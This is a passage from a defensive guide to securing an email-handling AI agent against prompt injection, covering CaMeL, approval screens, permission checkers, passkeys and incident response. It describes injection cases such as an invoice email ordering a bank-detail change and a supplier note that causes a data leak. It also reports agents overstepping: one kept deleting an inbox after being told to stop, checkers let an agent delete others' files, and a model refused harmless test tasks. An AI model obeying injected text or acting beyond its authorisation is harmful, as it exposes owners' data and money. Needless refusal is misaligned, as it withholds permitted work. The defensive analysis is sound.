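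If the agent needs a particular site, the owner can create a separate user for it there with fewer rights. If that user can view orders but not edit addresses, an injected instruction to change an address will fail because the site's own code enforces the limit.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The options so far apply to single tools. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a test for the whole agent. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

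- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes that send nothing out.

Meta applies the rule to an email agent in three ways. The agent can read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It can work without real private data, which removes B. Or it can write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which limits C. The firm can't do without private data, because its mail is private. It could accept only known senders, but an attacker using a stolen supplier account would still get through, so the firm is left with the third option.

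Meta says that an agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run without supervision. It admits that the rule fits background agents poorly, because human approval there is disruptive or ineffective. The firm's overnight agent is a background agent. The rule also applies to each session separately, so a notes file can undermine it by carrying a stranger's text into a session that opens no mail.

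Software can also apply such a rule partway through a task by withdrawing tools when the agent reads something untrusted. Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that this prevents an injection from leaking anything the planned task wouldn't have disclosed anyway. The software has to withdraw every tool an injection could use, no later than the first untrusted read, and never give one back. If it withdraws them later, the injection can act before they are gone.

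The proof covers injections that cause one tool call each, in agents that fix their plan before they read anything rather than choosing each step as they go, as ordinary agents do. A mail agent restricted this way can't reply to the message it has just read, which is a serious limitation. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every action would pass the same security test, so the owner has to measure separately whether the agent gets its work done.

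### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. The first, the planner, takes the owner's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never receives the text of an email. The second, quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them. When the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the software fetches the email and stores it under a label. The planner outputs an instruction to summarize whatever is under that label, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the software shows it to the owner. The planner receives only the label, so instructions in the email can't reach it.

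The planner may receive the reader's answer if software can verify that it is harmless, for example one word from a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to sorting documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a hostile document can cause its own misfiling but can't affect other documents.

For some jobs, an ordinary program can read the email instead of a model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests a team of agents that handles a company's incoming invoices. A malicious email came from a supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs, the note reached the agent that could register new payees. When a program that extracts a few fixed fields replaced the email-reading agent, no part of the note reached any agent in any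 run. This works because an invoice has predictable fields. It wouldn't help with summarising a complaint, because the agent needs the text itself.

Willison called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also doesn't stop every injection. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's. The planner then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

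### One email task through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this hole. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses a harmless task as an example: find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL would handle it like this:

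1. The planning model receives the request and the list of tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, has the other model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder. The planner writes the reminder's subject and text at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. It accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
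4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planner. Because the address came from the email, it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the firm's policy, which allows mail only to known addresses. If Bob's is known, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter asks the owner, and at night the reminder waits.

If the email contains an injection, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, but the check in the fifth step stops the message. The injection also can't make the agent forward old mail, because the program has no step for that and the email can't add one.

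*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each tag records a value's sources and who may read it. If the owner asked the agent to send Bob a contract, a policy could also check whether Bob was allowed to read it.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Three groups have measured how much work CaMeL still completes, all with AgentDojo or adaptations of it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided each job among several agents and ran CaMeL without data policies, so their results measure only the work lost to the fixed plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policies off and on.

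| Test and model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL without data policies | CaMeL with data policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Several agents, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | Not tested |
| Several agents, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | Not tested |
| Several agents, Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | Not tested |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | Not tested | 70.8% | 37.5% |

The Fable 5 figures exclude 52 of the 97 tasks, which the model refused even though they were harmless, perhaps because it recognised the test. The fixed plan hinders newer models much less, as they are better at anticipating what a task will need. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the remaining failures to tasks where the agent has to read something before it is clear that another step is needed.

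The data policies reduce the agent's completed work more. If the firm's agent had 40 jobs a night like the banking tasks, it would finish 15 with the policies on and 27 or 28 with them off. In the runs that Garby and colleagues could complete, none of 588 attacks succeeded with the policies on, compared with five of 622 with them off. On this test, the policies nearly halved the completed work to stop fewer than 1% of attacks. The test probably understates their value, because AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and two-thirds of the banking pairs call for an action that the planned program would never contain. An attacker who knew about the fixed plan would target the data instead, which only the policies protect.

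*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. With an adapted version of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 59 with SecureClaw, the system the paper introduces.

CaMeL also depends on the software around it. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks data, and Debenedetti and colleagues concede that someone has to write and update the policies. Protection can also fail between agents. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every agent ran CaMeL, but one agent put text from a database into its instructions to the next. The second agent treated the text as its user's words and emailed job applicants' data to an outsider. Passing the text separately from the instructions stopped every attack in their tests.

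Browsers are harder to protect this way. A planner that can't see the screen has to write out in advance what to do about every cookie notice and failed click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made this work on a test of ordinary computer tasks, keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive page could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan. Data policies don't help much against this, since a click might close a notice or delete a file. The firm should therefore prefer a mail tool with named functions to an agent that clicks through webmail.

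### When the work is to do what the email says

The main objection to all of these designs is that they block legitimate requests along with attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make this argument about tighter rules in general. Foerster and colleagues say a fixed plan can't handle tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data, and they call this a fundamental limitation. Following a supplier's emailed instructions for returning a faulty part would be one such task.

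In one of the banking tests, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can approve a particular piece of untrusted data in advance, which is partly why it completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against it, and both replaced the contents of that file with a false payment request. Without such approvals, the software blocks both the attack and the legitimate payment.

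Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant shouldn't take new instructions from untrusted data. The owner decides what kind of action to take, and the email only fills in the details. If the owner says "reply with the information the sender wants", the plan is to read the message, search recent mail and write a reply, whatever the sender asks for. They think this covers most uses of such an assistant, but admit that an injection could still influence what the reply contains.

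This works well when the owner makes specific requests. It works less well for an overnight agent told to handle all the mail, because the owner hasn't said what to do with each message. The owner can reduce this problem by writing plans in advance. The quarantined model labels each message as an appointment, an invoice or something else, and software runs the plan for that label. A hostile email can then trigger the wrong plan, but only one the owner has already accepted. Messages that fit no plan go to a person, so the less routine the firm's mail is, the more of it staff must handle themselves.

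### The example firm's new set-up

Suppose the firm gives the agent its own address and asks customers and suppliers to use it for appointments and invoices. Of the 150 daily messages, 60 now arrive there. Software deletes them after 30 days, so the mailbox never holds more than about 1,800. The agent can send one fixed reply offering free times, can prepare drafts, and matches invoices against orders for the morning. Its browser has no logins and opens only ten courier and supplier sites. These are the seven worst routes from the earlier inventory:

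| Route to harm | What the new set-up changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Old mail goes to a stranger | The agent can send only the fixed reply | Data hidden in a draft that a person sends |
| Old mail leaks through a web address | The browser opens only ten sites | A listed site that stores or displays what visitors submit |
| Clients receive false messages | The agent can't send its own text | A misleading draft that a person sends |
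| The agent changes a form on a logged-in site | It has no sessions and no sign-in mail | Forms that need no login |
| The agent shares files | It has no access to the document drive | Nothing, until someone connects the drive |
| False bank details in the notes lead to a payment | Software clears the notes after each run and takes account numbers from the firm's own records | A person who updates those records because of a false invoice |
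| A reset message opens another account | Reset mail goes to the main mailbox | Any service that someone registers under the agent's address |

If a successful injection now costs $1,500 to check and clean up (a guess, like the earlier losses), and that cost doesn't grow over a weekend, then at 0.044 successes a month the expected loss is $66 a month. The comparable figure for the unrestricted agent over an unattended weekend is $770. If attacks succeeded ten times as often, the restricted agent's expected loss would be $660, which is still lower.

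This takes staff time. If a person spends two minutes on each of the other 90 messages, that is three hours a day, or $1,980 over 22 working days at $30 an hour. This is more than the $704 a month that the limits save on average, though the average does not show the risk of losing $33,000 in one weekend.

A cheaper compromise is to move account recovery to another mailbox and let the agent read the main mailbox and write plain-text drafts, without a browser or a sending tool. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each of 90 drafts, the monthly cost falls to $495. The agent can see far more private mail than under the stricter set-up, but that mail can leave the firm only if a person sends it.

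## Setting approvals, protecting sign-in and preparing for a breach

The example firm's cheaper set-up relies on a person who checks 90 drafts a day. If the firm lets the agent do more than write drafts, someone may also have to approve payments and file shares, often while busy with other work. These approvals protect the firm only if the requests are rare enough to get attention and show what the agent is actually about to do.

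### Choosing which actions wait for a person

An action should wait if the firm can't easily undo it, or if it could give an outsider lasting access. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) advises requiring a person's approval before an agent pays anyone, uses login details, exports data, changes who has access or destroys anything. For the firm's agent, that could mean:

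| Action | What the request should show | What the person compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, payee and account number | The supplier's details in the firm's own records |
| Message to a new recipient | Full address, text and attachments | The customer list, or a phone call |
| File sharing | The files, who gets access and whether they can edit | What the client is supposed to receive |
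| Change to a password, recovery address or forwarding rule | The account and the setting, with its old and new value unless it is a password | Whether anyone at the firm asked for the change |

A product's built-in rules may not cover everything in the table. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the browser extension always asks before it changes permission settings, grants authorisations or enters potentially sensitive information. It is not allowed to make purchases or permanently delete files in any mode. Neither list includes sending an ordinary message, though the guide advises users to stay close when Claude sends messages in their name.

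Some actions need to be banned rather than sent to a person for approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model let some actions through and referred the rest to a person, 53.9% were blocked. People who set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance blocked only about 40%.

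The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Its "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. The study had no attacker, some of the excessive actions were mild, and Yan recruited part of the third group later, so the comparison isn't fully random. But the firm's agent has no reason to change a recovery address, so "never" is the better rule there, and a person can make the change by hand.

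### What the request has to show

Software outside the model has to hold an action that needs approval until a person answers, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan recalls a safety researcher whose agent had instructions to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The software should also write the approval request, because a hijacked agent can describe its action falsely. If the recipient or attachment changes after the approval, the software should ask again.

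An accurate approval request can still mislead if it shows only the last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request doesn't reveal that the report contains the raw rows.

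Their solution is a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which data went into each file. The request then states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and the user's original restriction appears on the same screen. They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
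|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 55% to 24%. At ten requests a day, the fullest version would take the firm less than three extra minutes. It still let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, and it helped least when the problem depended on several earlier steps.

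The approval request also has to reach a person. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies consent screens that appear in the agent's own browser, where the agent approves them and no human sees them. The firm should therefore send requests to a phone or computer that the agent can't control. If nobody answers, the software should refuse the request.

### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention as requests pile up. In the study with paid testers, participants blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most prompts are probably harmless. If email reviewers tire in the same way, the person checking 90 drafts should do them in several sittings.

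Some users stop reviewing actions and accept automatic approval because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports, and in 80 of them actions went through on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, but the gap suggests that they read the plans. The firm's owner could approve one plan for the night instead of forty small steps. The actions in the table would still need separate approval, since an owner who approves a plan at 6 p.m. can't anticipate an email that arrives at 1 a.m.

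Even an attentive user may trust the agent too much. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts did worse than others. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the task and are easy to check.

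Login systems have had a similar problem with approval fatigue. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency, describes attackers who send login requests until the user approves one just to stop the requests. NIST no longer accepts methods that only ask the user to compare two codes and press "approve". The user has to transfer a code from one device to the other. The firm could use a similar check for payments by leaving the last four digits of the account number out of the approval request. The approver would have to type them from the firm's own records, and the software would refuse the payment if they didn't match.

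### Letting software check the agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an automatic check works:

1. A detector scans text from files, web pages and other tools before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an injection, the software adds a warning but still passes the text on.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules let through certain low-risk ones, such as reading a file.
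3. A separate model makes a quick decision on the rest, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the same model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. Repeated blocks return control to a person or, in a scripted run with nobody to ask, end the run.

The checking model receives the owner's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. A hostile email therefore can't address the checker directly, which should help against emails that falsely claim the owner has agreed to something. However, the checker's input doesn't show where the agent got a value, so the checker can't tell when an account number came from a fraudulent invoice.

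In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The company wrote that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

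Anthropic later strengthened the checker with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic reports that the checker now misses 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that blocking 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and doubts that any version could stop an agent from running a malicious program that looks like a normal part of its task. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher found auto mode did not stop an injected action, and that Anthropic said it was working as designed.

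An outside test also found many misses. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in three products on maintenance jobs with no attacker. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user was meant to have authorised, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 and Codex's approved 78 of 84. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and a checker let the agent delete someone else's.

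These rates make the checkers look worse than they are. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, miss rates on those cases fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. When the agents repeated the jobs with the rules written down, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs.

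The firm's owner can apply this result without changing any software, by giving the agent more specific instructions. "Deal with the night's mail" gives a checker almost nothing to compare an action with. The owner could instead write that the agent may reply only to addresses on the customer list, may not pay anyone, share files or change settings, and must leave everything else until morning. The test doesn't show that such rules would stop an injection, but they make it harder for a checker to mistake a vague request for permission.

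The owner also has to confirm that the check is on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November, but scripted runs started in manual mode. An agent that the owner tested interactively may therefore follow different rules when a script runs it.

### Signing in without the mailbox

With a passkey or hardware key, the website sends a random challenge, and the user's device answers it using a secret key, usually after a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. No code arrives by email for a hijacked agent to read or forward. If a code goes to a phone instead, access to the mailbox alone is not enough to get into the account. Krebs on Security thought that even a text-message code would probably have stopped the Instagram takeovers. Phone codes are weaker than passkeys because a person can still type one into a fake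 website.

All of this depends on keeping the second proof away from the agent. The agent could get it if its computer displays the phone's text messages, or if a password manager in its browser holds passkeys or generates codes. A hardware key left in the agent's computer is safer because it usually needs a touch, but someone might touch it out of habit.

A weaker fallback can undo the protection. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, an account with an emailed password reset and a hardware key needs both the mailbox, E, and the key, H:

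X ⇐ E ∧ H

Suppose the website lets a user who has lost the key replace it through an emailed link. Then the mailbox is enough to satisfy the key requirement as well:

H ⇐ E

Substituting E for H gives X ⇐ E, so the mailbox opens the account again. The attacker only has to obtain one more email.

NIST bars services from emailing sign-in codes but exempts recovery codes, so a service that follows the rule can still use the mailbox for recovery. Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*, about an earlier draft of the guidelines, explains that sign-in resists phishing only when every available method does. Likewise, sign-in resists mailbox theft only when every available method does.

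Removing the fallback can lock out the real user. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who loses their password, second-factor devices and backup codes loses the account for good. NIST says services should encourage users to keep at least two separate means of signing in, so that they rarely need account recovery.

For the example firm, this could mean registering two hardware keys with each important account, keeping one for daily use and the other in a safe with printed backup codes. The owner should start with the mailbox, the domain account, payroll and the password manager. Where a service requires email recovery, the recovery address should be the second mailbox, which only people can read.

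### Records to keep before a breach

After a hijacking, the owner will need to know what the agent read, what it did and which settings changed. TechRepublic recommends logging tool calls, authorisation decisions, the resources an agent accessed and unusual sequences of privileged actions. For this firm, the records should include:

- the full prompt, with emails and web pages as the model received them
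- every tool call and its result, including the complete web address of each request
- every approval request, with what it showed, who answered and when
- every change to the agent's notes and scheduled jobs
- the mail provider's record of logins, forwarding rules and connected apps
- the document drive's sharing history.

The services behind the 40 accounts should keep records too. NIST requires a dated record when someone adds or renews a means of signing in, and recommends noting the device or internet address involved. The owner should find out whether customers can see these records and how long the services keep them. Ninety days is a reasonable minimum for the firm's own logs, since false bank details can sit in the agent's notes for weeks before anyone uses them.

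The agent must not be able to edit or delete the logs. Only a few people should be able to read them, because they contain copies of private mail and perhaps reset codes that still work.

### What to do after a hijacking

Suppose the owner checks the log at 6 p.m. on Saturday and finds that the agent forwarded a password-reset message to a stranger at 2 p.m. If the account can move money, someone should phone the bank or payroll provider immediately and ask for a freeze. Meanwhile, the owner works through the rest in this order:

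1. Stop the agent, its scheduled jobs and any other agents it passes work to. Save copies of the logs, the agent's notes and the suspicious email, because later steps will delete some of the evidence.
2. End all sessions in the mailbox and on every site the agent's browser was logged in to. Closing the browser isn't enough, since a website may still accept a session that the attacker has copied.
3. Revoke connected apps and file shares. Start with the agent's own permission to read the mailbox, then remove outside accounts from the document drive. Claude in Chrome also keeps a list of sites where the user has given standing approval, and the owner can withdraw it in the settings.
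4. Check forwarding rules and recovery addresses, first for the mailbox and then for the domain account. Look for filters that delete security alerts or move them out of sight. The new reset messages must not reach the attacker.
5. Reset accounts from a clean device, meaning one that the agent never used. After the mailbox, take the domain account, the password manager and payroll. At ten minutes each, the 35 accounts that the mailbox can unlock would take nearly six hours, so the owner should do the most damaging ones first. In each account, end the sessions again and remove any phone, passkey or recovery address that the firm didn't add.
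6. Clear the agent's memory, including its notes, condensed histories and saved tasks, and delete the hostile email from the mailbox. Restore only notes that a person has checked.

The owner should leave the agent off until the firm has used the logs to find out how the attack worked and has blocked that method. If clients' data or money was involved, the firm should warn them by phone, because they have reason to distrust its email. The law may also require the firm to notify a regulator, sometimes within days.

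These steps are worth rehearsing once with a test account, because the button that ends all sessions can be hard to find in a hurry. The instructions and phone numbers should be on paper, because the steps may lock everyone out of the document drive.
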